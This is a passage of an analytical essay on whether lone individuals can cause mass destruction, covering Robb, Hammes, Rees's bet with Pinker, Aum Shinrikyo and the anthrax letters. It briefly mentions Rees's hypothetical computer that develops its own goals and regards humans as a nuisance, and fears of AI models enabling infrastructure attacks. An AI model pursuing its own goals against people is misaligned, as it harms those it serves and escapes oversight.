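The book's examples are nearly all groups, so the idea of one man doing the same is an extrapolation. Robb explained the step from groups to individuals in a reply quoted in Zenpundit's *Superempowered Individuals and 5GW*. He argued that individuals were becoming more productive in warfare through rapidly improving tools, connections to a global community and ways of earning money beyond state control. He expected the change to become "transformational" once technologies of self-replication reached their full potential. Robb's forecast therefore ultimately depends on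 the same premise as Joy's, although he had played down biological weapons.

Critics doubted the premise that disruption is easy. Glenn Reynolds accepted the general trend in a review for City Journal, but noted that air forces had tried to disable enemy systems for nearly a century and had always found it harder than they expected, because people repair damage and route around it. A commenter on Safranski's post cited the German economy in the Second World War, which kept working under devastating attack with only telephones, radios and paper files to coordinate it.

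### Hammes and a fifth generation of war

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine Corps colonel, returned the focus to biological weapons. He belonged to a school that divides modern war into generations. The first relied on massed soldiers, the second on firepower and the third on manoeuvre. The fourth is a form of insurgency that uses political, economic, social and military networks to convince an enemy's leaders that they cannot win at an acceptable cost. Hammes (2007) proposed a fifth, in which individuals or very small groups use new technology, above all biotechnology, to do damage that once required the resources of a state.

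Hammes paid more attention to motive than Joy or Robb did. He held that a group's motives are a strong indication of how it will fight and what limits it will accept. Using a United Nations manual on negotiating with armed groups, he sorted them as follows:

- Reactionary groups form to protect a threatened community. They generally use conventional weapons and seldom threaten anybody outside their own area.
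- Opportunistic groups want money or power, and often claim a religious or national cause to make their crimes look legitimate.
- Ideological groups, such as al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, are the most dangerous, because their cause can justify any weapon and they have no territory to retaliate against.

Many groups are a mix of types, and a group can change type. An ideological movement that comes to govern an area has a population to protect, as a reactionary group does. This is a serious objection to the assumption that motives are fixed, and it comes from someone who was very worried about biological attack.

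The classification also explains why contagious disease attracts so few groups as a weapon. Hammes expected most to hesitate for fear of killing their own people. He argued that ideological groups would not hesitate, because they believe a higher power will either protect their members or reward them after death. That describes some religious movements well, but it leaves out secular ideologies whose followers expect no afterlife.

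Hammes thought that the fifth generation might have begun with the anthrax letters of 2001, which disrupted Congress for months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. Nobody had been arrested by 2007, and he inferred that one person or a very small group was responsible, since a larger group would have leaked information. This reasoning has some merit, since in Friedman's telling the FBI traced Yousef through an accomplice who went back to the truck-rental agency to ask for a $400 deposit. But Hammes had to describe the anthrax attacker as acting for "an unknown cause", which fits poorly with his theory that loyalty to a cause drives the new kind of war. The FBI later attributed the letters to a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, whose skills and materials came from a state programme.

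By June 2008 Hammes had a clearer idea of who would fight this way. JINSA's *T.X. Hammes on 4th Dimension Warfare* (2008) reports a talk in which he named the losers from globalisation as Western workers whose jobs were moving to Asia, fundamentalist movements and, most ominously in his view, environmental radicals. He expected them to share a cause and an online community but generally act alone or with a few others. That description fits many later attackers who picked up an ideology online, but it also fits millions of people who never attack anybody. One of Hammes's own examples of devotion to a cause in 2007 was a woman who lived in a redwood tree for two years and hurt no one.

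In the same talk he predicted that these "coalitions of the angry" were much more likely to use a common explosive than a nuclear weapon, because it was cheap, deadly and easy to get. If attackers choose weapons for convenience, many of them won't switch to biological weapons until those become easier to get and use than bombs.

Not everyone in the school accepted a fifth generation. William Lind, who helped introduce the four generations in 1989, denied that lone gunmen were fighting a war. He thought that isolation and rage fed both lone violence and insurgency. But in the column that Zenpundit quotes, he argued that war needs a purpose others can share and fight for, whereas only the gunman knows the emotions behind a school shooting. The distinction matters because a government can negotiate over a shared purpose or discredit it, which it usually can't do with a private one.

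### Echevarria's criticism

Antulio Echevarria, a historian at the US Army War College, rejected the scheme of generations before Hammes added to it. His *Fourth-Generation War and Other Myths* (2005) objects first to the sequence. Each generation is supposed to replace the last, but insurgency is older than the massed armies of the first generation, and firepower mattered at least as much as manoeuvre in the Second World War. The scheme also compares unlike things, since firepower is a means of fighting and insurgency is a form of war. If the generations don't form a sequence, the fact that fighting units get smaller from one to the next is no reason to expect that they will shrink to one person.

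His second objection concerns the attackers. Early writing on the fourth generation described highly intelligent terrorists who would infiltrate a society in small groups and make it collapse from within. Echevarria compared them to German storm troopers and to characters in science fiction. Real organisations such as Hamas and Hezbollah ran schools, clinics and sports clubs, and drew money and shelter from the people who used them. States supplied weapons and safe havens. Echevarria saw al-Qaeda's mass killing as a way to provoke a massive response that would set off a general uprising of Muslims.

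The third objection is that the theorists had expected robots and directed-energy weapons, but the September 11 hijackers used box cutters and civilian aircraft. Echevarria also mentioned the Rwandan genocide, in which the killers used machetes and assault rifles. They killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, far more than any terrorist has. The genocide required no advanced technology, but it did require many willing participants.

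Lind, in *On War #149*, dismissed the monograph as a rant and a red herring. It is polemical, but its history is sound, and it weakens Robb's and Hammes's arguments where they rest on a trend. It is less effective against the possibility that a new weapon could break that trend. Organisations needed popular support in 2005 partly because their methods required many people and a lot of money, and Echevarria did not consider what would happen if they no longer needed so much of either.

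### Edward Snowden and the forecast for 2027

Seven years after the book, in *War*, an extract from a speech, Robb (2014) presented Edward Snowden as the first person to declare war and win. Snowden had taken secret documents from the National Security Agency and given them to journalists. Robb called this "moral war", in which the weaker side spreads fear and distrust until the other side's alliances break. As evidence, he cited technology companies that had become less willing to help the agency and a $4.5 billion contract that Brazil had withheld from Boeing.

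Snowden's case differs from the original claim in almost every part. He opposed one country's surveillance system rather than the world. He killed nobody, and he said he wanted the public to be able to judge what its government was doing. Snowden's power came from his job, as Robb himself stressed, because the agency had to give him access to data and powerful tools for him to be any use. Giving everybody better technology would not put more people in that position. He also relied on newspapers to publish the material and on Russia to shelter him.

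"Winning" also became easier. Elkus had already argued in *A Question of Super-Empowerment* that even severe disruption does not matter if the basic policy stays the same, and that the WikiLeaks disclosures had not significantly altered American war policy. Snowden did better by this test, since Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in 2015. That is an impressive result for one person, but, like Jody Williams's treaty, it is far from mass destruction.

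Robb's 20 years end in 2027. He wrote "perhaps" and "as little as", so that was the earliest date he thought likely. As of December 2026, nobody has come close to declaring war on the world and winning. He was right that small groups would do expensive damage to networks. In 2021 a criminal attack on Colonial Pipeline's computers shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. The group responsible then said its goal was to make money, not to create problems for society.

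Robb underestimated how well systems recover. He told Joyner that oil would have reached $100 a barrel if al-Qaeda's 2006 attack on the Saudi plant at Abqaiq had succeeded. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit Abqaiq and cut Saudi output by about half. The price of oil rose by some 15% in a day, to about $69, and fell back within weeks as repairs went ahead. The oil market was less tight in 2019, so the comparison isn't exact. The American and Saudi governments blamed Iran, so a state was probably behind the most successful attack of the kind Robb described.

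In *Drone Hedgehogs*, Robb (2026) argues that cheap autonomous weapons have allowed medium-sized powers to fight superpowers to a standstill. His examples are Ukraine, which by his figures makes about 7 million drones a year, and Iran, which makes roughly 100,000 larger ones. Both depend on Chinese motors, chips and batteries. Technology did help the weak against the strong, as he had predicted, but the weak were countries with factories and tens of millions of people, and no individual could produce drones on that scale.

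Robb now seems to worry more about the opposite danger. In an interview with the podcast Trust Revolution, he described a small group with access to the network using AI to watch and manipulate everyone else. In June 2026, he called AI executives' warnings about their products self-serving, because strict controls would protect their companies from competition.

### Two heirs in the AI era

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, brought back the example of bin Laden in February 2025. In the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*, he worries that "some truly evil person" might seize control of part of modern life and use it to harm innocent people. He said North Korea, Iran and Russia might misuse AI for a biological attack. He wanted governments to monitor the private companies that develop AI, and he supported export controls on advanced chips.

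Friedman's bin Laden had grievances, an organisation and a government that sheltered it. Schmidt, who was answering questions on the radio rather than presenting a theory, described only an evil person with a tool. Calling the attacker evil does not explain how many people he wants to kill or why he would choose disease, and the only remedy it suggests is keeping the tool away from him.

Friedman (2026) went further the following year in *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, responding to Anthropic's decision in April to give that model only to about 40 technology companies. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Friedman concluded that if the model became widely available, any criminal, terrorist group or small country could attack major infrastructure,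 work previously done by intelligence agencies and private experts. He wrote that he was not exaggerating in saying that "kids could deploy this by accident", and imagined a child telling a parent that he and his friends had taken down the power grid after school.

A child who does this by accident has no grievance for a government to address, so the remedies from 2001 would not help. Friedman developed new remedies with Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, and they mainly concern the supply of the technology. He wants the United States and China to cooperate to keep it from bad actors, companies to release the strongest models only to responsible governments and firms, and defenders to use the time this gains them to repair their software. That time was short, because Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-use model with safeguards, in June. Robb reports that the government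 then restricted it and that Anthropic withdrew it for a while. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, is now open to the public.

The danger looks much larger if the argument doesn't depend on anger. Only a tiny share of the people with access to a destructive tool would want mass death, but if the tool can also cause it by accident, everyone with access is a possible source. If a billion people used such a tool and one in ten million of them caused a disaster by mistake each year, there would be a hundred disasters a year, regardless of the four assumptions about motive.

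Young people have caused similar trouble before, though on a smaller scale. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself far faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers, a large part of the internet at the time. A 15-year-old in Montreal carried out the February 2000 attack on large websites that Joy cited. He did it on purpose, to impress other hackers. The child in Friedman's column is more like the boy in Montreal than Friedman's word "accident" implies, because somebody who takes down a power grid with an AI system has usually asked it to attack something. He may not want anyone to die, or may not have thought about it, but he still has a motive, and a far more common one than bin Laden's.

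## Martin Rees's forecast of bioterror or bioerror, and the bet on it

Martin Rees, a cosmologist who was Britain's Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025, had raised Friedman's 2026 worry about unintended disasters 25 years earlier, in a short statement for Edge's *What Now?* (2001) after the September 11 attacks. He wrote that advances in biology terrified him most. He predicted that thousands or even millions of people would soon be able to cause an epidemic, and that whoever did so might be a fanatic or "merely incompetent rather than malign".

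Rees expanded on this in his book *Our Final Century* (2003). He had put a question mark after the title, but his publisher deleted it, and the American publisher renamed the book *Our Final Hour*. Its best-known claim is that civilisation has no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. That figure covers everything from nuclear war to physics experiments that go wrong, and The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called it "pretty much guesswork". The book's argument about individuals is more specific, and Rees bet money on it.

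### Why one person could be enough

Rees started, like Joy, from the spread of ability. He expected the number of people able to misuse biotechnology to reach the millions.

Joy expected weapons that copy themselves to magnify the damage. Rees added that a connected world spreads the effects of any attack further. Aircraft carry an infection between continents within days, cities depend on constant deliveries, and news coverage spreads panic. In a 2003 article for Times Higher Education, he argued that people would also know that nobody could prevent the next attack, and that society might slowly decay as a result. An attack could then do lasting harm without killing a large part of the population.

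In *Martin Rees*, a lecture on the world in 2050, Rees (2014) said that English villages kept functioning when the Black Death halved their populations, but that a modern society could break down as soon as its hospitals overflowed, when the death rate was still a fraction of one percent. COVID-19 came close to testing this. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2% of the world's population, and hospitals overflowed in northern Italy, New York and Delhi. Governments closed schools and borders, but power, food supplies and public order mostly held. Rees seems to have underestimated how much strain a modern society can take, much as Robb did with the oil market, though he might still be right about a disease that killed twenty times as many people.

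Rees granted that very few people in any country would want to do such a thing, but thought that technology would become so powerful that even one could be too many, a point that Nick Bostrom later built an essay around. He also stated the fixed-motive assumption more openly than most writers. In the Times Higher Education article he allowed that drugs and implants might have changed people's personalities by mid-century, but thought it likely that "there will still be disaffected or embittered loners". There will almost certainly be some, but most embittered people never hurt anybody, and the size of the risk depends on how many loners there are and what they want to do.

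Rees thought a world in which millions of people could each destroy civilisation would be too unstable ever to come about. In the nearer term, he forecast that some individuals would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, perhaps within a decade. No individual has used disease to kill on that scale, in that decade or since. This doesn't refute Rees, because he was forecasting what people would be able to do, and they may have been able but unwilling.

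### From the virus writer to the eco-fanatic

In his early statements, Rees imagined the attacker as a "fanatic or weirdo" who needed no organisation, and compared such a person to someone who writes computer viruses. The comparison suggests somebody with no political demands, who acts out of mischief or to show off.

The comparison with computer viruses is a poor guide to mass murder. The hobbyists who wrote viruses around 2003 were willing to damage strangers' computers, but presumably few of them would have killed the owners. Kurzweil had already argued that people write more viruses because viruses don't kill. The comparison works better for recklessness, which is closer to an accident than to terrorism. Somebody might release an organism to see what it did and find the results much worse than expected, as Robert Morris did with his computer worm in 1988.

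By 2014 Rees had in mind a different person, an "eco-fanatic" who believed that the planet had a few billion people too many. In the lecture and in *Existential Risks*, a conference paper from about the same time, he argued that extremists with well-defined political aims were unlikely to use disease, because they could not predict where it would spread. This would not deter the eco-fanatic, whom Rees called his worst nightmare.

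The eco-fanatic wants deaths as an end in themselves and does not mind who dies. He therefore fits the supply assumption, as neither Kaczynski nor Herbert's vengeful biologist quite did. He is very unlike Friedman's angry man, who hates a particular enemy and belongs to a community that an epidemic might also reach.

This makes the motive more convincing but implies fewer attackers. If unpredictability deters everyone with a political aim, most known terrorists would not switch to contagious disease even if it became easy to use. The danger would then come from people who find indiscriminate killing acceptable, such as Rees's hypothetical eco-fanatic. The number of violent extremists in the world would be little help in estimating how many such people there are.

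Rees may also overestimate how much the danger to their own side deters governments from using bioweapons. In 2021 he and Steven Pinker wrote that governments "will always be inhibited from releasing bioweapons" for this reason. But Japan's army spread plague and cholera in China in the early 1940s, and reportedly infected many of its own soldiers.

The attackers in Rees's later writing also need skill. In *On the Future* (2018), quoted in a New Statesman review, Rees points out that "technical expertise doesn't guarantee balanced rationality", and adds that the global village will have village idiots with global range. Some experts are irrational, but Rees doesn't estimate how often someone is both irrational in the particular way a lone attacker must be and disciplined enough to complete a difficult project.

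### Surveillance, drug laws and AI

The Independent's reviewer found only two remedies in Rees's 2003 book: narrowing the gap between rich and poor, and preparing to tolerate surveillance previously found only in police states. Less inequality might help with attackers who have a grievance, but it would do nothing about an attacker who thinks there are too many people.

Surveillance might catch that person, but in the conference paper Rees called universal surveillance "unpalatable", while conceding that some risk would remain without it. He had still not resolved the problem in June 2026, when he told Physics Today that "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen" and that he worried about how to remove the risk without intrusive surveillance (*Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, 2026).

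Rees expects little from regulation. He has often said that whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere, and that rules on biotechnology will be as hard to enforce as drug laws. But drug laws fail largely because millions of people want to buy drugs, and far fewer want to cause an epidemic. The comparison fits risky research better, because scientists and companies can advance their careers or make a profit from it, so it supports Rees's fear of accidents more than his fear of attacks.

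Rees usually treats AI as a separate danger. In the 2014 lecture he imagined a computer that would let its controller dominate international finance and strategy, and another that developed its own goals and regarded humans as a nuisance. The first computer would concentrate power in a few hands, whereas he feared that biotechnology would spread it to millions. He helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. In an interview for Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, he noted that experts disagreed widely about whether human-level AI was near. He ranked bioerror and bioterror first among the risks of the next 10 to 20 years. In a later interview on the podcast Keen On America, after systems like ChatGPT had appeared, he still considered biological threats and the collapse of networks the greater near-term danger.

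### The terms of the bet

Rees made his prediction public in 2002 on Long Bets, a website run by the Long Now Foundation. New York Press' *Smile!* (2014), a review of the American edition, quotes the book's version, in which Rees had staked $1,000 that by 2020 "an instance of bioerror or bioterror will have killed a million people". The official prediction on Long Bets is that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. Under the detailed terms, casualties include people who need hospital treatment, so the official version is considerably easier to satisfy than the book's.

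Because bioerror means an accident, natural epidemics do not count.

Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist who had written two books about long-term declines in violence, poverty and disease, accepted the bet in 2017 for $400. Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that both sides must stake the same amount and that the winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice. Even odds appeal to someone predicting an event only if they think it more likely than not or mainly want publicity for a warning. The Independent's reviewer reported that Rees hoped to lose but expected to win.

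An even chance over the 18 years from 2002 implies a risk of nearly 4% a year, assuming independent events and a constant rate. Righetti's central estimate for epidemics started by a handful of attackers is 0.15% a year, about a twenty-fifth of that, even though it includes much smaller epidemics. If Righetti is roughly right, nearly all the risk Rees was betting on must have come from accidents, larger groups or governments.

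The delay until 2017 made the bet a weaker test of Rees's forecast, because at most four years remained. At a constant risk of 4% a year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is about 86%. If the risk had instead risen steadily from zero in 2002, which is closer to what Rees believed, the chance is about 76%. Someone who fully accepted Rees's original forecast should therefore have expected Pinker to win.

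### Pinker's case and Rees's reply

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an essay the two men wrote together for the New Statesman, sets out both positions. Pinker agreed that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme cases are unlikely but not astronomically so, but he doubted the forecast for several reasons. He argued that people take pessimists more seriously than optimists, which encourages predictions of doom, and that those predictions have all proved false. He also argued that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened probably won't happen in any given period, and that complex plots tend to fail through accidents, incompetence, defection or surveillance.

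Pinker argued that few people are "eager for senseless destruction", and that fewer still would also have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen. On the Long Bets site, he supported the first claim by arguing that if such people were common, every city would have bombings, mass shootings and sabotage every day, whereas these events are rare enough to make headlines.

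Pinker's observation is useful evidence because it separates motive from ability. Anybody can start a fire or drive a car into a crowd, so a lack of laboratory skill cannot explain why so few people do. The observation shows that willing killers are rare, but not how rare. It is compatible with one person in ten million wanting mass death, because a city of ten million would then have only one such person, who could not attack it every day. Rees had also said that such people were very few.

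The two men disagree more about Pinker's second step. Rees thinks that technology will raise the share of people with enough knowledge and skill, and if so, the result of Pinker's multiplication grows every year. Cheaper equipment does not make anyone more disciplined, though it may shorten the work that requires discipline. Defection is mainly a problem for groups, since a lone attacker has no accomplices to betray him, but working alone also means he needs to have all the necessary skills himself.

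Pinker's appeal to the past has a similar weakness. An absence of catastrophes is good evidence about the future if conditions stay the same, but Rees was arguing that people's ability to cause one would grow. Rees in turn assumed that enough people would always have the motive.

Rees answered that progress in health and wealth accumulates slowly, whereas one disaster can undo many years of it, so rare extreme events account for most of the total risk. Even one successful attack would be too many if its effects spread worldwide. This is a reason to spend money on prevention, but it does not make an attack likely. A 1% yearly chance of an event that kills ten million people averages 100,000 deaths a year, which deserves a great deal of attention, but Pinker would still be wise to bet against it at even odds. Rees and Pinker agreed that the world had been badly prepared for COVID-19 and remained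 so for later biological risks.

### How Pinker came to win

COVID-19 easily reached the scale that Rees had predicted. The science writer Matt Ridley reports in *Wuhan wager* that it had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. That toll would satisfy even the stricter wording in Rees's book, but only if the pandemic began with a human error or an attack.

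When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed to people from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed by email to wait because they thought a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied coronaviruses, was possible. According to Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not.

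In *Steven Pinker*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) explained that he and Rees had taken the rule from a forecasting site because their own terms were too vague. Late in 2024, Metaculus' forecast for *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* was 2%. Ridley went through the list of agencies that December and said that Public Health England no longer existed, the Chinese agency would never blame a Chinese laboratory, and most of the others had taken no position.

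The deadline passed without the two statements, so Pinker won by the agreed rule. Neither man seems to have announced payment or a formal settlement since. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely, but that was after the deadline, and the CIA is not a health agency.

Pinker won the bet but thought it more likely than not that he had done so on a technicality. He told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and he and Rees had agreed that a laboratory origin would mean Rees was right. Rees also thought a leak had become more likely, but he told Ridley he hoped nobody would ever find out, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China.

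Many specialists, however, lean toward an animal origin for COVID. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, 23 members of the World Health Organization's advisory group on the question wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports this view, though they did not consider the matter settled.

### Why the origin of COVID-19 says nothing about attackers

Commentators treated the origin of the virus as a test of which man's view of the world was right. A 2021 article in UnHerd concluded that if a bioerror had caused the pandemic, people should listen more to those like Rees and less to Pinker. That is reasonable advice about laboratory safety, but a leak would not show that Rees was right about lone attackers.

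The official wording joins two forecasts with "or": that somebody will set out to kill a huge number of people and succeed, or that somebody doing legitimate work will make a terrible mistake. If the pandemic began with a laboratory leak in Wuhan, it was the second kind of event. The researchers would have been trying to understand coronaviruses, and an infected technician would have been as much a victim as anybody else. Proof of either a leak or an animal origin would therefore not show how many eco-fanatics exist, whether they would choose disease or whether they would persist.

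The two forecasts also depend on different populations. The risk of error grows with the number of people who work with dangerous pathogens and with how careless they are, while the risk of terror grows with the number who have the skill and also want to kill indiscriminately, at most a tiny share of that population. Better ventilation and training would therefore mostly reduce the risk of error, while background checks might reduce the risk of terror but would not prevent mistakes by tired researchers.

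The years of the bet provide some evidence about attackers, whatever started the pandemic. Between 2002 and 2020 nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with anything like a million casualties. If the chance of such an attack had been 10% a year, the probability of seeing none in that period would have been about 17%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 84%. The record therefore counts against very high estimates of the risk but cannot distinguish between the lower ones that serious forecasters defend. It also can't show whether potential attackers lacked the ability or the desire. A bet that also counted serious failed attempts would have provided more evidence about motive, because even a failed attempt shows that somebody wanted to attack.

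## Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and what attackers have wanted

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also made the best-documented failed attempt to kill large numbers of people with disease. Nearly every writer who fears the lone mass killer cites Aum, usually alongside the anthrax letters of 2001. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) found that security services and policymakers still treated the sect as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism long after the attack. Aum is a narrow basis for general conclusions, because very few terrorist groups have resembled it.

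### A sect with money and scientists

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara, founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara predicted in 1985 an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that it was inevitable but that members would survive it, and finally that the cult should bring it about. Aum spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections and received only a token number of votes, and this defeat seems to have prompted the last change in his teaching.

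The group had started killing earlier, on a small scale. After a follower drowned by accident during a ritual in 1988, Asahara had the body burned in secret. In 1989 members killed one of the dead man's friends, who wanted to leave the group, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. Each crime made it harder for those involved to back out.

By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, offices in three other countries and a Russian military helicopter. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. But the cult's scientific judgement was uneven, and several members went to an archive in Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine.

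In 1990 and again in 1993, Aum members sprayed what they hoped were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. The targets in 1990 included the parliament, the Imperial Palace and Narita airport. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek's best guess is that Aum never had a dangerous agent, and he thinks it would probably have failed at a later stage even if it had obtained one.

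Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult to find out what had gone wrong. They blame the failure partly on how the leaders ran the cult, according to the summary reprinted by Wittes (2011) in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. The leaders did most of the weapons work themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from people with the right skills. The hierarchy also gave control to people who were badly placed to judge the work. Secrecy thus helped hold Aum back, although Kurzweil had warned that a ban on research would leave terrorists with a monopoly on expertise.

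Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, found Aum's failure fairly reassuring, reasoning that mass killing by disease must be difficult if a group with so much money, dedication and motivation could not do it. Danzig and colleagues were less reassured, because Aum persisted through accidents and repeated failures and eventually succeeded with a chemical weapon.

### The Tokyo attack and the police

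On 20 March 1995 members of Aum released sarin, a nerve agent, in five train cars on three subway lines during the morning rush hour. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, counting only people who received benefit payments as injured. A fourteenth victim died in 2020, and Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* puts the injured at more than 6,000. Aum killed 27 people in all, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, which describes the subway attack as part of Asahara's plot to hasten Armageddon and overthrow the government.

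The attack also had the more practical purpose of obstructing the police. Aum's leaders had learned that the police were about to raid the cult's buildings, and the three subway lines it attacked all pass through Kasumigaseki, the station for the national police and the main ministries. The year before, the cult had used sarin in the city of Matsumoto against judges who were due to rule in one of its land disputes, and killed eight people. So even a group that wanted the world to end used its one effective weapon largely to get out of legal trouble. The biological attacks are better evidence that Aum wanted mass death, since spraying a capital city would have done little to solve its legal problems.

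The police could have stopped Aum much earlier. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. Japan also had no law against making poison gas. Yet Danzig and colleagues concluded that even this lax policing badly disrupted the weapons programmes. When officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult assumed that a raid would follow, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not restart the biological work until 1992.

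Rees fears that only intrusive surveillance would find a lone person making a pathogen. Aum would probably have been exposed by ordinary police work investigating several murders, a land fraud and a bad smell. A person working alone would leave police fewer such leads, but would also have no followers to staff facilities like Aum's.

After Aum's biological weapons failed, Asahara decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the US government deliberately set such a trap. But if American warnings did draw Asahara to biological weapons, as he claimed, then warnings about a weapon can create interest in it.

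### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two United States senators. There were at least four letters and possibly five, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which lists 22 cases of the disease. Eleven people had the inhaled form, and five of them died, including two postal workers.

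The investigation lasted more than eight years. The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, a scientist it later cleared. In February 2010 the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins as the sole attacker (*Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*). Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, so no court tested the evidence.

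The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) set out the government's case against Ivins. Investigators linked the spores to a flask in his care. They also cited the unusual hours he had spent alone in the laboratory at night before the mailings, and e-mails and behaviour that they considered incriminating.

The science was weaker than the government had suggested. The FBI had asked the National Academies to review it, and the review committee found that the FBI had identified the strain correctly, but that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). One committee member called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The committee did not examine the rest of the case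 or say that Ivins was innocent, and it seems fair to treat him as the probable attacker.

His alleged motive is even less certain. The Washington Times (2008), citing newly unsealed court documents, reported that officials thought Ivins might have wanted to show people how important his vaccine was. By their account, his vaccine work was failing, critics had blamed an anthrax vaccine for Gulf War syndrome, and he was becoming paranoid. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a court-authorised group of psychiatrists and other specialists, later studied his records. *The Amerithrax Case*, the panel's report, found a long history of mental illness that should have kept him from getting a security clearance. It suggested several motives, including revenge and a need to save his career.

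The letters are evidence about the sender's motive, whoever the sender was. Those to news organisations told the reader to take penicillin, and those to the senators said that they contained anthrax. Somebody who wanted as many deaths as possible would not have warned the victims in time for treatment. The sender was reckless with other people's lives but apparently wanted to cause alarm, as the vaccine theory would predict.

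### Was either a superempowered individual?

Aum's attacks depended on an organisation. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried them out, but thousands of followers supplied the money, buildings and labour.

Like al-Qaeda, the cult could draw the motive and the skills for an attack from different members, while a lone attacker needs both. Asahara wanted the apocalypse but had no scientific training, and he could not have made a nerve agent without followers who had it. Most of those followers had joined in search of a spiritual purpose. The five men who released the sarin included a heart surgeon and three physics graduates, and they would probably never have attacked anyone if they had not met Asahara.

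If Ivins was the attacker, he did act alone, but his skill, equipment and anthrax came from the government laboratory where he had worked for more than twenty years. Like Edward Snowden, he got his power from his job. Nothing in the FBI's account depends on a technology that had recently become cheap or easy to use.

Neither attack killed on the scale that Joy and Rees feared. A month after the Tokyo attack, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb he built with one accomplice. He killed about six times as many people as Aum did in its whole history, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

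### A lot of people watching

The best-known general claim about what terrorists want is older than both cases. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that the attraction of nuclear weapons would be the fear and publicity attached to the word "nuclear" and that terrorists had little interest in mass destruction. *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (Jenkins, 1977) contains the line that made the argument famous: "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead."

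Jenkins based his argument on what terrorists had done and what they could hope to gain. Between 1969 and 1975 American nuclear facilities recorded 288 threats or violent incidents, including 240 bomb threats and 22 fires or attempted fires. The only known casualty was a wounded night watchman. Terrorists could already have killed far more people with ordinary explosives than they did. He also doubted that a nuclear bomb would be much use for blackmail. A group that wanted a permanent change of policy would have to keep up the threat indefinitely, risking discovery or betrayal the whole time.

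Jenkins made fun of people he called "Apocalypticians", who believed in a kind of Murphy's Law: "If something bad can be done, someone bad will do it." He thought they could turn out to be right, but that they took the idea on faith. Joy and Rees made a similar argument a generation later.

People who quote the maxim tend to leave out Jenkins's exception for mentally disturbed individuals. Lunatics, as he called them, were responsible for many of the known schemes of mass murder, and a few might use a nuclear weapon if they got one. They were the people least able to get one, and that would change only if their abilities improved enormously or the task became much easier. Jenkins had therefore described the superempowered individual about twenty years before Friedman coined the term. His maxim was about organisations with political aims, so it offers little reassurance about anyone else.

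The maxim became less accurate even for organisations. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar who had also worked at RAND, challenged it in the 1990s, arguing that religious terrorists had fewer reasons to limit the killing, as Miller recounts in *Catastrophe Update*. Jenkins himself revised it in 2006, writing in *The New Age of Terrorism* that many terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". The worst attacks of the 1970s killed tens of people, those of the 1980s killed hundreds, and September 11 killed thousands.

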